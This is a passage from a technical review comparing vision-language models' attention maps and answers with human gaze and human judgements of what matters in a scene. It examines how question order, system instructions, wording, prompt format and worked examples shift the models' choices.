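Another way to control for centre bias is to change the viewer's goal while keeping the picture the same, since a map that always favours the middle stays the same when the goal changes. Zhang (2026) did this in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, using 4,887 everyday scenes and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma 4 26B.

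Ten people had searched each scene for an object such as a bottle or a clock, and ten others had looked at it to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models matching prompts. With the search prompt, the models had to point to the object if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to every place they would examine before deciding. With the memory prompt, they had to point to the places they would "naturally look at", in order. Unlike Wang and Vallejo's prompt, neither prompt listed the kinds of things that attract people's gaze. Each model answered 20 times per picture, and Zhang combined the first five points of each answer into a map.

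These are the average correlations between the models' maps and people's gaze. "Viewers" are the people preparing for the memory test.

| Scene and prompt | Qwen and searchers | Qwen and viewers | Gemma and searchers | Gemma and viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object present, search prompt | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Object present, memory prompt | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Object absent, search prompt | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
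| Object absent, memory prompt | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

In every case, a model matched people better when it had the same goal. The high scores for visible objects are the least surprising, since people look at a stop sign once they find it and the model only has to locate it. Scenes without the object are a harder test because the model has to infer where a bottle, for example, is likely to be. Both models matched people moderately well in these scenes.

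Zhang also subtracted each memory map from the search map for the same scene to show where attention moved when the goal changed. The models' difference maps correlated with people's at 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma when the object was present, and at 0.31 and 0.25 when it was absent. A little of this correlation may still come from a shared shift away from the centre, because the models favoured the middle only under the memory prompt and people also looked somewhat further out when searching than when memorising.

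In earlier work with these image sets, DeepGaze II, which was trained on human fixations during free viewing, scored 0.46 on the memory task, 0.24 on searches with the object present and 0.30 on searches with it absent. A network trained on gaze from these image sets scored 0.59, 0.68 and 0.54 on the same three tasks. Qwen predicted ordinary viewing about as well as DeepGaze II and searches much better, though Zhang knows of no gaze data in its training. The network trained on these image sets still did better than Qwen, except on searches with the object present.

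The two models predicted where people searched but not the order. When an object was missing, Qwen often began its written reasoning by concluding that it wasn't there, and only then listed places where it might have been. A person looking for a bottle checks those places to find out whether it is there. The model's points are best read as predictions of where a person would look, made after the model has already reached its conclusion.

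Under the memory prompt, Qwen's reasoning was about visual prominence. In one buffet scene, it picked out a pineapple pie for being "very eye-catching". The prompt had asked it to rank places by how likely they were to draw its attention, so salience was a reasonable basis for its choice, but a person asked what matters in the same scene might name the guests or the occasion. Zhang acknowledges that written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer.

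### Reading attention weights

Christian and colleagues compared the attention weights of models writing captions with the gaze of people doing similar tasks, rather than asking the models where people would look. To find out which component makes a model's attention more like a person's, they trained four small captioning models that differed only in their components.

Two of the models encoded the image with a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up a picture from small neighbouring regions. The other two used a vision transformer (ViT), which relates all parts of the image to one another. In each pair, one model used an LSTM as its decoder, the part that writes the caption, and the other used a Transformer. An LSTM is an older design that carries a running summary from one word to the next, while a Transformer compares each new word with everything before it. Every model divided the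 image into 196 patches, and the researchers averaged each patch's weight over all the words of the caption.

The study also tested two much larger ready-made models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. The last two columns show the match that remains after removing what the centre baseline can explain, as a share of a human ceiling adjusted in the same way.

| Model | Social | Description | Social, centre removed | Description, centre removed |
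|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN and Transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT and Transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |

Among the four trained models, the choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation in alignment as the choice of encoder. The decoders also differed in size and depth, so the way the LSTM attends may not fully explain its lead. Christian and colleagues point out that their best small model, with about 63 million parameters, roughly matched Molmo, but this is true only of the raw scores. Much more of the small model's score came from the middle of the picture, so with the centre removed, Molmo is 10 points ahead on the social task and 35 points ahead on description.

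The LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches, while people concentrated on about 18 patches in the social task and 26 in the description task. An even spread can still get a raw score of 89% because the researchers used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the patches. A patch with a weight of 0.0052 ranks above one with a weight of 0.0051, just as it would with a weight of 0.5. The Transformer models concentrated their attention more, on the equivalent of 91 to 148 patches, but less often on the patches where people looked.

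Choosing the best attention head also raises a model's score. A Transformer has many heads, each with its own set of weights. Christian and colleagues reported the head that best matched human gaze, out of 32 in their own Transformer models, 128 in Qwen3.5 and 784 in Molmo. They chose the head on some pictures and scored it on others, so the match isn't just luck. But Molmo's 94% describes only its most human-like head, and the other 783 may behave quite differently.

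### A change of task without a change of prompt

People's gaze changed with the task. Their average gaze maps for the social and description tasks had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was about 0.75 for the LSTM models, whose attention changed less than people's did, and about 0.35 for the Transformer models, whose attention changed more. The human figure compares two different groups of students, so some of the difference between their maps will reflect who was in each group.

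This change came from training that altered the models' weights. The models received no new instruction, so the result doesn't show that instructions redirect a model's attention. The researchers first trained each model on ordinary captions and used that version for the description task. They then trained it further on 3,299 captions about what people in photographs were paying attention to, and used the resulting version for the social task. Zhang's study is better evidence on prompts because it kept the model the same and changed only the prompt.

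### Why attention need not explain the answer

An attention head combines information from all the patches. If patch $i$ has attention weight $\alpha_i$ and carries the vector $v_i$, the head passes on

$$o=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

An attention map shows only the attention weights $\alpha_i$. A patch's contribution also depends on its value vector $v_i$ and on what later layers do with the result. Suppose a patch of carpet has a weight of 0.9 and a patch of dog has a weight of 0.1. At full weight, the carpet's vector would raise the score of the word "dog" by 0.1, and the dog's vector would raise it by 3. After weighting, the carpet adds 0.09 and the dog adds 0.30. The dog patch therefore contributes more than three times as much to the word's score, even though the map shows the carpet with nine times the weight.

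Attention maps are also hard to interpret because models tend to put large weights on a few fixed positions, whatever the picture shows. Researchers call these positions attention sinks, and Zhang had to blank out two corners of every attention map because of them. Earlier layers also mix information between patches, so when the model uses the carpet patch to process a word, that patch may already carry information about the dog.

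Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-4B's internal maps with the scores from their object-removal study, which measures an object's importance by how much the description changes once the object is gone. They made one map from raw attention weights and two with methods that also use gradients, which estimate how a small change inside the model would affect its output. For each map, they ranked the objects by the highest value within each object's outline. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) with the removal scores was −0.34 for raw attention and −0.30 and −0.24 for the other two. If there are no ties, a correlation of −0.34 means that the attention map puts about two thirds of all pairs of objects in the opposite order to the removal scores.

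The negative correlation is harder to explain than one near zero, which would have meant that attention was uninformative. The way the researchers combined the maps may have contributed. They kept the highest value each place reached for any word in the description, so a single unimportant word such as "the" could make an object look important.

Object removal is also an imperfect measure. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes two problems with it. Other objects can make up for the missing one, as balloons and party hats do when a birthday cake is removed. The edit can also create a strange scene. If an editor erases the table next to two people fighting but leaves the plates, the plates float in the air, and a description that mentions this will make the table seem essential.

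Even so, removing an object directly tests whether the answer depends on it, which reading the attention weights does not. The negative correlations are a good reason not to assume that an attention map shows what the model treated as relevant, but they come from one small model and one way of combining the maps. Other methods give better results on other tests. Zhang compared the models' attention with human gaze, after subtracting the attention that the rest of the prompt received and choosing the layers that worked best on 54 trial pictures. For searches with the object present, the correlation was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.63 for Gemma. Under the memory prompt, Gemma's correlation fell to 0.13, although the points it named had reached 0.43, so its answers could match human gaze fairly well even when Zhang's method found little sign of this in the weights.

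### Drivers watching for an accident

The studies so far used still pictures, but Ryu and Wallraven (2026) used video in *Mind the Gap*. They tracked the eyes of 30 licensed drivers who watched two-second clips from 100 traffic videos and judged whether an accident was about to happen. Half of the videos ended in an accident. They compared the drivers' gaze with gradient-based maps from open models. They divided each frame into seven categories, such as vehicles, people, road and sky, and ranked the categories by how much attention each received relative to its size.

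The ranking from InternVL-3, the best open model, agreed with the drivers less than they agreed with one another, and the gap stayed about the same as the accident approached. The model matched people best when their priorities were steady and less well when those priorities shifted to something new, such as an overhead sign. The categories are coarse, so a model that concentrated on the wrong pedestrian would still get credit for attending to people.

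Ryu and Wallraven also tried adding advice such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" to the prompt. The open models' predictions improved by about 7%, but InternVL-3's ranking moved no closer to the drivers'. Better answers also rarely went with more human-like maps. Alignment differed reliably between high- and low-accuracy videos in only one of six conditions, normal driving with the added advice. The study doesn't show whether the models can judge a scene without attending to it as people do, or whether the gradient maps miss what the judgements depend on.

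### Predicting gaze from descriptions

Researchers can also get a gaze map from a model without asking it for points or reading its weights. Wen, Skaza and colleagues used the object-removal scores as a map, on the theory that people look at whatever they need to understand a scene. One version used descriptions by GPT-5.4 and the other used those by Ovis2, an open model. Neither version involved training on gaze data.

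They tested the maps on two sets of pictures. The first was 36 of the staged photographs by Murlidaran and Eckstein, seen by 45 viewers who had to describe the scenes. The second was 40 other pictures that 6,720 museum visitors aged 5 to 72 had viewed freely. For each picture, they measured how long people looked at the object with the highest score. On both sets, people looked at the objects chosen from the models' descriptions about as long as at those chosen by DeepGaze IIE, a program trained on fixations, with no significant differences.

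The pictures in each staged pair look alike but show different events, so they also test whether a map follows the meaning of a scene. DeepGaze's maps for the two pictures had a median correlation of 0.95, so they barely changed. People's gaze maps correlated at 0.25, and the maps from descriptions at 0.50 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Ovis2. Noise may explain some of the difference between the description maps, since each is based on only five descriptions. Comparing two maps of the same picture, each made from new descriptions, would measure this noise.

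A program that predicts gaze well can still miss the object that matters most to people. DeepGaze was the strongest of the gaze and salience programs the researchers tested, but on the 307 scenes from the earlier removal study, its top object was the one most critical to human descriptions in only 46% of cases. GPT-5.4's descriptions identified that object in 63% of cases, compared with 73% for people. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.4, because the researchers calculated its scores and the human target with the same edited pictures and the same formula.

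## How the question and the system instruction change the answer

A prompt can change a model's answer by changing how the model processes the picture, or by changing only what the model takes from the processed picture. In many models, a question placed after the picture can do only the second. Experiments show that rewording a prompt often changes the answer a good deal, but fewer show that the new answers are closer to people's.

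### What a later question can affect

In models built like LLaVA, the encoder processes the picture without access to the prompt. The language model then processes the image and text tokens with causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it (*Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, 2025). The usual order is system instruction, picture, question, according to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025). The image tokens can therefore draw on the system instruction but not on the question. The answer comes last, so it can draw on all three.

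Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in Qwen3-VL-8B in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They showed the model a living room with a sleeping cat and a television showing football, and asked what sport was on and, separately, what the cat was doing. When the picture came before the question, the image tokens were identical for the two questions at every layer, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. When the question came first, the similarity fell to 0.825 by the last layer. So in a model like this, if the picture comes first, "What stands out?" and "What needs attention?" draw on the same image tokens.

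Putting the question before the picture usually lowers accuracy, even though the model could then process the picture with the question in mind. On NaturalBench, where a model must get four related picture-and-question pairs right to score, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35% with the question last and 27% with it first. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found that prompts with the picture first did better across three models and three benchmarks.

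Putting the question before the image changed the image tokens. In one example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. Abhinandan and colleagues found the word closest to each image patch's vector, and for some patches it changed from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase". The model still answered wrongly. Hundreds of image tokens now separated the question from the answer, and the model gave the question less than half as much attention when answering as it did when the question came after the image.

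The researchers also blocked the answer position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, because attention weights don't show what an answer depends on. When the question came last, blocking it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Blocking the picture had no effect, presumably because the question's tokens already contained the relevant information from the picture. When the question came first, blocking the picture lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and blocking the question had almost no effect.

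Writing the question both before and after the picture brought the NaturalBench score back to 35% and raised the score on Winoground, a test of matching similar captions to similar pictures, from 32% to 38%. The questions in these benchmarks have right answers and aren't about what matters in a scene, so we don't yet know whether moving or repeating the question would change which element a model names.

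### System instructions and exceptions

A system instruction normally comes before the picture, so it can change the image tokens inside the language model. Abhinandan and colleagues found that even a generic instruction, which described an assistant giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", changed the tokens slightly. Moving the instruction from after the picture to before it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 34% to 35% on NaturalBench and from 28% to 32% on Winoground. The instruction mentioned nothing in the pictures, so the result shows that its position matters a little, but not that a role such as "safety inspector" would direct the model to particular objects.

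*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, 2026) found that when the text states a goal, models mark the relevant objects within the representation of the picture itself, and later layers strengthen the attributes the goal calls for. The marking worked in much the same way across objects, tasks, and both artificial and natural pictures. In models where each token can attend only to earlier ones, this can happen only if the goal comes before the picture.

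In some models, however, the question or instruction affects how the image is encoded. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that receives the instruction. When it was shown an apple with an "iPod" label, its attention followed the instruction, while an ordinary encoder's attention stayed the same. The question also affects encoding in a model that can crop or enlarge the picture after reading it, because it helps decide which part the model encodes again.

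Giving image tokens access to the instruction doesn't guarantee that the right ones change. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested two robot-control models with this access, π0 and π0.5, by replacing the name of the requested object with the name of another object in view. In π0.5, the tokens covering those two objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the tokens covering neither. In π0, those tokens changed only about half as much as the others.

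Gemma-3-27B is a partial exception. Each of its image patches can draw on all the others, including later ones, and its accuracy was about the same wherever the question appeared. But a question placed after the picture still can't change its image tokens.

### Hints and captions for GPT-4o

The most direct test of how added text affects performance on a measure of human priorities comes from an earlier paper on HVSBench, the benchmark built from people's gaze. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models See Like Humans?*, Lin, Ye and Lau (2024) gave GPT-4o a hint about human vision with each question. For questions about the most prominent object, they defined it as the one that attracts the largest share of fixations. They also told the model that closer objects seem more salient, that salient objects often appear near the centre, and that colour and depth contrast matter.

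In separate trials, the researchers added either a short human caption or a detailed description of the picture. They call the hint trial a test of the system prompt, and the caption and description trials a test of the question prompt. These are the shares of correct answers.

| What GPT-4o received | Most prominent object | Number of prominent objects | Comparing and ranking objects | Gaze in free viewing | Gaze in search |
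|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.314 | 0.451 | 0.362 | 0.374 | 0.402 |
| With a hint | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.334 |
| With a human caption | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.346 | 0.361 | 0.419 |
| With a detailed description | 0.427 | 0.481 | 0.380 | 0.347 | 0.379 |
| Guessing | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.295 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| People | 0.768 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.756 | 0.900 |

The hint closed about 24% of the gap between GPT-4o's answers and people's on questions about the most prominent object, 19% on counting, and only 5% on comparing and ranking.

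The hint may have raised GPT-4o's score on prominence without improving its judgement of the pictures. It partly explained what the question meant, since "salient" can also mean large or important. It also gave the model a rule about the centre that it could apply to the box coordinates in the answer options without considering the picture. That rule isn't reliable, because in the sample question quoted earlier, the correct box is only the fourth closest to the centre out of five. Lin and colleagues had also criticised GPT-4o for relying too much on size and position, and the hint encouraged it to rely on closeness and position.

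The captions probably helped because people who caption a picture usually name what they find prominent, so the caption gives the model part of another person's answer. It contains little information about how the remaining objects rank, which may be why the score for comparing and ranking fell slightly. A detailed description covers more objects and raised that score by about as much as the hint did. Neither captions nor descriptions are much use to a household robot, because it has nobody to describe the room.

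GPT-4o's free-viewing score was already no better than guessing, so the drop from 0.374 to 0.348 isn't evidence that it lost an ability. But its search score fell from slightly above guessing to clearly below it, and the hint may explain why. Both tasks used the same hint, which mentioned that gaze often begins at the centre of the picture but gave no advice about searching. One search question asked where a viewer looking for a sink had paused longest. Of the four options, one was almost in the centre and the correct one was far to the left. A model that followed the remark about the centre would have got this wrong. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that prior knowledge made the model settle on particular places too soon.

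### How many answers changed

The changes in accuracy understate how much the hint affected GPT-4o's answers. Suppose that, out of $n$ questions, a hint turns $a$ wrong answers into right ones, $b$ right answers into wrong ones, and $c$ wrong answers into different wrong ones. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{a-b}{n},\qquad \text{share of answers changed}=\frac{a+b+c}{n}\ge\frac{|a-b|}{n}$$

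Many answers can change even when accuracy changes little. If 30 of 100 answers become right, 19 become wrong and 20 move from one wrong option to another, 69 answers have changed but accuracy rises by only 11 points. For the most prominent object, GPT-4o was right about 31% of the time without the hint and about 42% with it. The published scores imply that at least 10.7% of its answers changed. The share could be as high as 100%, because the questions it got right with the hint could all be different from those it got right without it, and its other answers could have moved from one wrong option to another.

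Finding the exact share would require comparing the answers question by question. Running the same prompt twice would show how many answers change by chance.

HVSBench also includes several versions of each question, such as which object is "the most salient", "the most visually prominent" or "attracts the highest visual attention". But the published scores combine these versions, so they don't show the effect of wording.

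### Ten neutral ways to ask

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used artificial pictures to measure how wording affects a model's choice. Each picture combined two or three objects, and the model had to choose one name from a list of 16. Some pictures placed two objects side by side or one above the other. Others had the name of one object written across a photograph of another, such as the word "bicycle" over a cat. Naming either object was acceptable, so the choice showed which one the model favoured. More than 54,000 people judged the same pictures, giving ten answers per picture.

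The researchers tried five questions on Qwen3.5-9B, each with two versions of the instruction about how to reply. None of the ten prompts favoured either object, but the model's choices varied widely between them. Depending on the prompt, it chose the photographed object over the written word in 69% to 99% of cases, so at least 30% of its answers for those pictures must have differed between the two most extreme prompts. It chose the left object in 51% to 69% of cases and the upper object in 61% to 79%.

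The wording never reversed the model's overall preference. It also had little effect on some other preferences, such as between foreground and background objects, which varied by at most 4.5 points. So a neutral rewording can change many individual answers without reversing the overall preference.

Some wordings also produced answers much closer to people's choices than others. People chose the photographed object 67.5% of the time. "Choose the option that matches this image" lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate to 69%, while a request to classify the image raised it to 99%. But a model can match the overall rate without choosing the object in the same pictures as people do, and a wording that suits one model may not suit another. With the standard question, InternVL3.5-8B chose the object only 57% of the time, so it would need a wording that raises its rate.

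The list of options also affects the answer. When the list contained only the two objects in the picture, Qwen3.5-9B's preference for the upper object fell from 62% to 50%, but its preference for the photographed object over the written word barely changed. Wording and options seem to affect the answer most when a model has no strong preference, which may also apply to home scenes with several plausible answers. Gavrikov and colleagues also mention earlier work on pictures that can be seen in two ways, where rewording the question changed models' interpretations more than editing the picture did.

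### Prompts that favour one answer

The researchers then wrote prompts that asked about a particular part of the picture, such as "Which option best describes the left half of the image?" Another model, GPT-6 Luna, refined these prompts on one set of objects, and the final test used different objects. The table shows how often each model chose the target before and after. "Coarse shapes" refers to pictures that combined the blurred outlines of one object with the fine detail of another.

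| Target | People, neutral question | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed object | 67.5% | 93.4% → 99.0% | 56.7% → 98.4% | 88.0% → 96.5% |
| Written word | 32.5% | 6.6% → 98.7% | 43.3% → 98.7% | 12.0% → 98.5% |
| Foreground object | 59.5% | 51.9% → 75.7% | 54.4% → 54.6% | 52.9% → 68.4% |
| Coarse shapes | 79.5% | 44.1% → 56.5% | 60.4% → 67.5% | 55.8% → 63.1% |

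How far a prompt moves a model's choices is a poor guide to whether it makes them more like people's. The prompts had their largest effect on the choice between the object and the word, where they moved every model away from people's ordinary preferences. The changes for coarse shapes were smaller and brought all three models closer to people. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B went from choosing the foreground less often than people to choosing it more often, and both ended up further from the human rate than they started.

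This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the people answered only the neutral question. If asked to name the written word, people would presumably do so nearly every time, just as a model following that instruction does. A fair test would give people and models the same request, as Zhang did with searching and memorising.

An older experiment, in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), allows a rough comparison of this kind. It used pictures that give one object the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. With a neutral instruction, people name the shape 96% of the time. When experimenters told people to ignore the shape and name the texture, the figure fell only to about 70%. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best prompts the researchers found moved the share of shape answers between 72%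 and 49%.

Changing the instructions shifted the model by about 23 points and people by about 26, so the model responded about as strongly as people did. But it remained 21 to 24 points below them under both instructions. The figures are only a rough guide because they come from different experiments, and an automated search wrote some of the model's prompts using the test pictures.

### Why some prompts fail

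The encoder in these older models kept information about both shape and texture in the image tokens. The language model then chose one, with nearly all its confidence on that answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 18% of cases, so the object it didn't choose usually wasn't its second most likely answer.

A prompt can't select something that the image tokens don't represent clearly. In the 2026 study, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to name the objects from the models' internal vectors at each layer. Prompts worked almost perfectly when objects were side by side, one above the other or paired with a written word, and classifiers at the best layers named these objects with 96% to 99% accuracy. Prompts worked much less well in three other cases, where the classifiers' accuracy reached at most 86% for foreground and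 background objects, 72% for coarse and fine detail, and 49% for objects in different colour channels.

The researchers also trained extra tokens that are fed into the encoder with the picture. These raised the rate at which the model chose a foreground, background, coarse or fine target to between 87% and 99%. The picture evidently contained the information needed, but the prompts had not got the model to use it.

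Weak image tokens are only part of the explanation. A classifier could identify most foreground and background objects, yet the best prompt for InternVL3.5-8B raised its choice of the foreground by only 0.2 points. The extra tokens also pass into the language model, which may account for part of their effect. This suggests that asking for "small but important details" in everyday scenes may not help if the encoder has hardly represented them, but none of these studies tested that request.

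### Better prompts for some tasks

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether prompts made models' answers about 40 ordinary photographs more like people's. The 15 tasks ranged from naming objects to saying where one might sit. Each of the 18 models received three kinds of prompt: the exact instructions given to people, prompts developed with GPT-4o-mini to sound as human as possible, and prompts that each model wrote for itself.

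The researchers scored the answers with a human-calibrated distance,

$$\mathrm{HCD}=\frac{d_{HM}-L}{U-L}$$

where $d_{HM}$ is the distance in meaning between human and model descriptions, $L$ is the usual distance among people describing the same picture, and $U$ is a high value for descriptions of different pictures. A score of 0 means the model's answer is as close to people's as they are to one another. At 1, it might as well be about another photograph. If $L$ is 0.3, $U$ is 0.8 and the model's distance is 0.4, the score is 0.2.

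| Kind of task | Prompts developed with GPT-4o-mini | Prompts written by each model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Emotions, safety and beauty | 0.23 closer to people | 0.14 closer |
| Sounds, smells and other sensations | 0.27 closer | 0.13 closer |
| What might happen next | 0.18 closer | No reliable change |
| What one could do there | No reliable change | No reliable change |

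With the human instructions, the scores for sensations were about 0.33, so an improvement of 0.27 brings them close to the human level. Some of the improvement may be stylistic, since people wrote about 14 words per answer across the study and models wrote about 56. A prompt that makes a model write more like a person could lower the distance without changing what the model picks out as important.

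The task closest to the question of relevance was to name ten things in the scene, or the ten most important if there were more. It belonged to the general-knowledge group. Prompts made no reliable difference to that group as a whole, but the models were already fairly close to people there, which left less room for improvement. The researchers don't report the effect on the ten-things task separately.

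The models had the most room for improvement on tasks about what one could do in a place, such as listing possible actions, finding places to sit, and giving directions to guide a blind person through the scene. None of the prompts helped, and newer models did no better than older ones. In a second experiment, the gap between models and people remained even when the models were told the layout explicitly, and the researchers concluded that it reflected more than writing style. They also found that collections of image captions contain little language about what a person could do in a scene. If the models never learned this, better prompts may not be able to bring it out.

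Prompts can give only limited help when an object's relevance depends on how people would move through a scene. A shelf corner at head height, for example, matters because someone could walk into it. A model that is poor at working out how people would move through a room may leave the corner out even when asked to name anything that matters.

### Cues in the question

A question can also steer a model too strongly. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HumanPCR*, tested more than 30 models on pictures and videos of people. In the hardest part, the models had to answer questions about videos using evidence the questions didn't mention. They struggled to look for this evidence and relied too much on cues in the question. More advanced techniques helped only slightly.

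The same habit could cause trouble with a robot in the bathroom where a woman has slipped. Someone might reasonably ask it, "Is the floor wet?" The answer "yes" may be correct, but it leaves out the woman. To answer well, the robot has to notice that something the question didn't mention matters more. An experiment could ask the same models and people both this question and an open one, and count how often they mention the woman in response to each.

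## Completion prompts, dialogue prompts and examples

The wording of a question such as "Is the floor wet?" narrows a model's answer. The format of a prompt can also narrow it, even when the request barely changes. For the picture of the woman who has slipped in the bathroom, a researcher could give the model a sentence to finish or ask it a question as a user would. The answers in this table are invented.

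| Form | What the model receives with the picture | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion-style prompt | "The most important thing in this picture is" | "the woman lying on the floor." |
| Dialogue prompt | "What is the most important thing in this picture?", between the markers for a user's turn and an assistant's turn | "This is a bathroom with white tiles. A woman seems to have fallen. If she is hurt, call for help." |

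After "is", English grammar calls for a noun phrase or a clause, which makes words such as "the" and "a" likely and a description of the whole room unlikely. The model might still not name an object, because "safety" or "that she needs help" would also fit.

The dialogue markers, by contrast, trigger habits the model learned in instruction tuning, such as describing everything, hedging or giving advice. A base model has learned only to continue text, with or without pictures. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, and the markers appear throughout this training. Such a habit may explain why the model in the home study answered a picture of a crying man with a remark about keeping bathrooms clean.

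A change of format can therefore raise a model's score by making it name an element more often, even if its choice of element stays the same. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer names an element, and $r$ the probability that a named element is the one people chose. The expected score is $qr$. If $r$ is 0.8 in both formats but $q$ is 0.5 for the dialogue prompt and 0.95 for the completion-style prompt, the score rises from 40% to 76%.

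Abbo and Belpaeme gave every model a user's question, so their results can't show how the models would have responded to a sentence to finish. The nearest evidence is about how further training affects accuracy, not how prompt format affects relevance. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further to reason before answering. On OK-VQA, which tests models with picture questions that require outside knowledge, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored lower than the original (32% against 59%), but the reasoning version of Llama 3.2 11B scored higher (49% against 20%).

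OK-VQA compares the text of each answer with a list of accepted answers, so much of this difference may come from how the models phrased their answers. On A-OKVQA, a related test that GPT-4o mini graded, the two Qwen versions scored only three points apart.

### Earlier answers in the prompt

A dialogue can also contain earlier turns, which the model reads before it answers. In *Which AI Sees Like Us?*, Ghamati, Dehkordi and Zaraki (2025) similarly gave models earlier answers about a video, which shows two people talking and lasts just over seven minutes. An eye tracker had recorded the gaze of eleven people as they watched it. The researchers noted whether viewers looked at the person on the left, the person on the right or the surroundings. For each of 60 frames, they gave the viewers' target a short label, such as "man in striped shirt".

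LLaVA 1.5 7B received the frames and named what it would gaze at. In the memory condition, it also received its answers to all earlier frames. Four text-only language models instead received LLaVA's descriptions of either one frame or five consecutive frames and named the target. The score is the cosine similarity between the words of the answer and those of the label, with more weight on rarer words.

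| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.311 | 0.121 |
| Gemma | 0.088 | 0.013 |
| Llama | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.046 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek | 0.038 | 0.057 |

LLaVA's fall is large, but its prompts with and without memory also differed. The prompt without memory asked what would grab its attention and limited the answer to 30 words. The one with memory asked whether anything had changed, what was happening now and how confident LLaVA was, with no word limit. With memory, LLaVA was therefore answering different questions, probably at greater length.

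Length alone lowers this score. If a label has $L$ different words, an answer has $n$, they share $m$, and all words have equal weight, the similarity is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{Ln}}$$

An answer that includes all four words of a label scores 0.50 if it has 16 different words and 0.25 if it has 64. The measure is fair to short and long answers only if the longer answer repeats the same words in the same proportions, although Ghamati and colleagues describe it as fair to both. Length is probably only part of the reason for LLaVA's fall, because its answers would have needed more than six times as many different words to explain all of it.

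Ghamati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of memory from that of the changed prompt. They argue that longer prompts would have hurt every model, whereas DeepSeek improved. This argument isn't strong, because models can react differently to the same wording. DeepSeek also improved only slightly, and it reused phrases such as "man in black shirt" in 25 of the last 30 frames. Repetition works while viewers keep looking at the same man, but a household robot that repeated itself this way could miss the moment when someone falls.

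The other results are not very informative. Llama's change was not statistically significant. About 40% of Qwen's answers were in Mandarin, and the researchers scored these as zero because the labels were in English.

### Examples that teach a format

Worked examples in a prompt can set the format of the answer, show the model which kind of element counts as relevant, or supply an answer for it to copy. A higher score after adding examples could come from any of these.

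In *VL-ICL Bench*, Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) separated the effect of learning the answer format from the other effects of examples by grading answers in two ways. They gave six models examples from two sets of questions about pictures and one set of captions. Under the usual automatic scoring, which compares wording, some models improved slightly as the number of examples grew. When a language model graded the same tasks for meaning, the improvement almost disappeared. In one question set, the expected reply to some questions is "unanswerable", so under automatic scoring a model that writes "I don't know" gets no credit until the examples show it the right word. A relevance study that scored answers this way would have the same problem if the expected answer were "none" and a model wrote "nothing in particular".

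Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tried one, two, four and eight examples and reported the best result, which biases the comparison in favour of examples. With examples, Llama 3.2 11B's score rose from 54% to 75% on a test of reading text in pictures and from 20% to 44% on OK-VQA. Both tests score answers by their wording. On three tests graded by GPT-4o mini, the model gained at most 1.3 points.

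The format of examples can also lower a model's score. LLaVA-CoT, the reasoning version of Llama, scored 56% on a hard reasoning test without examples. It scored 42% with eight examples that gave only the final answer, and 51% with eight that also included reasoning. The short answers may have led the model to reason less. Similarly, in a home scene, example answers as short as "the pan" could keep a model from adding that the pan is on fire.

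### Examples that show what to report

Zong and colleagues also built tasks in which only the examples show what to report. In one, the model sees photographs full of text, with a red rectangle around some of it, and must infer that it should copy only the text inside. With the best number of examples, GPT-4V's score rose from 39% to 50% and Phi-3-Vision's from 8% to 42%. In another, the model sees coloured shapes with a note naming one property, such as a colour, and must infer that it should count the matching objects. GPT-4V's score rose from 6% to 42%.

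These tasks resemble choosing a relevant element, because the picture contains many things and the examples single out one kind. Zong and colleagues point out that a detailed question could have replaced the examples. Examples are more useful when the researcher can't easily put the rule into words, as may well be the case with relevance.

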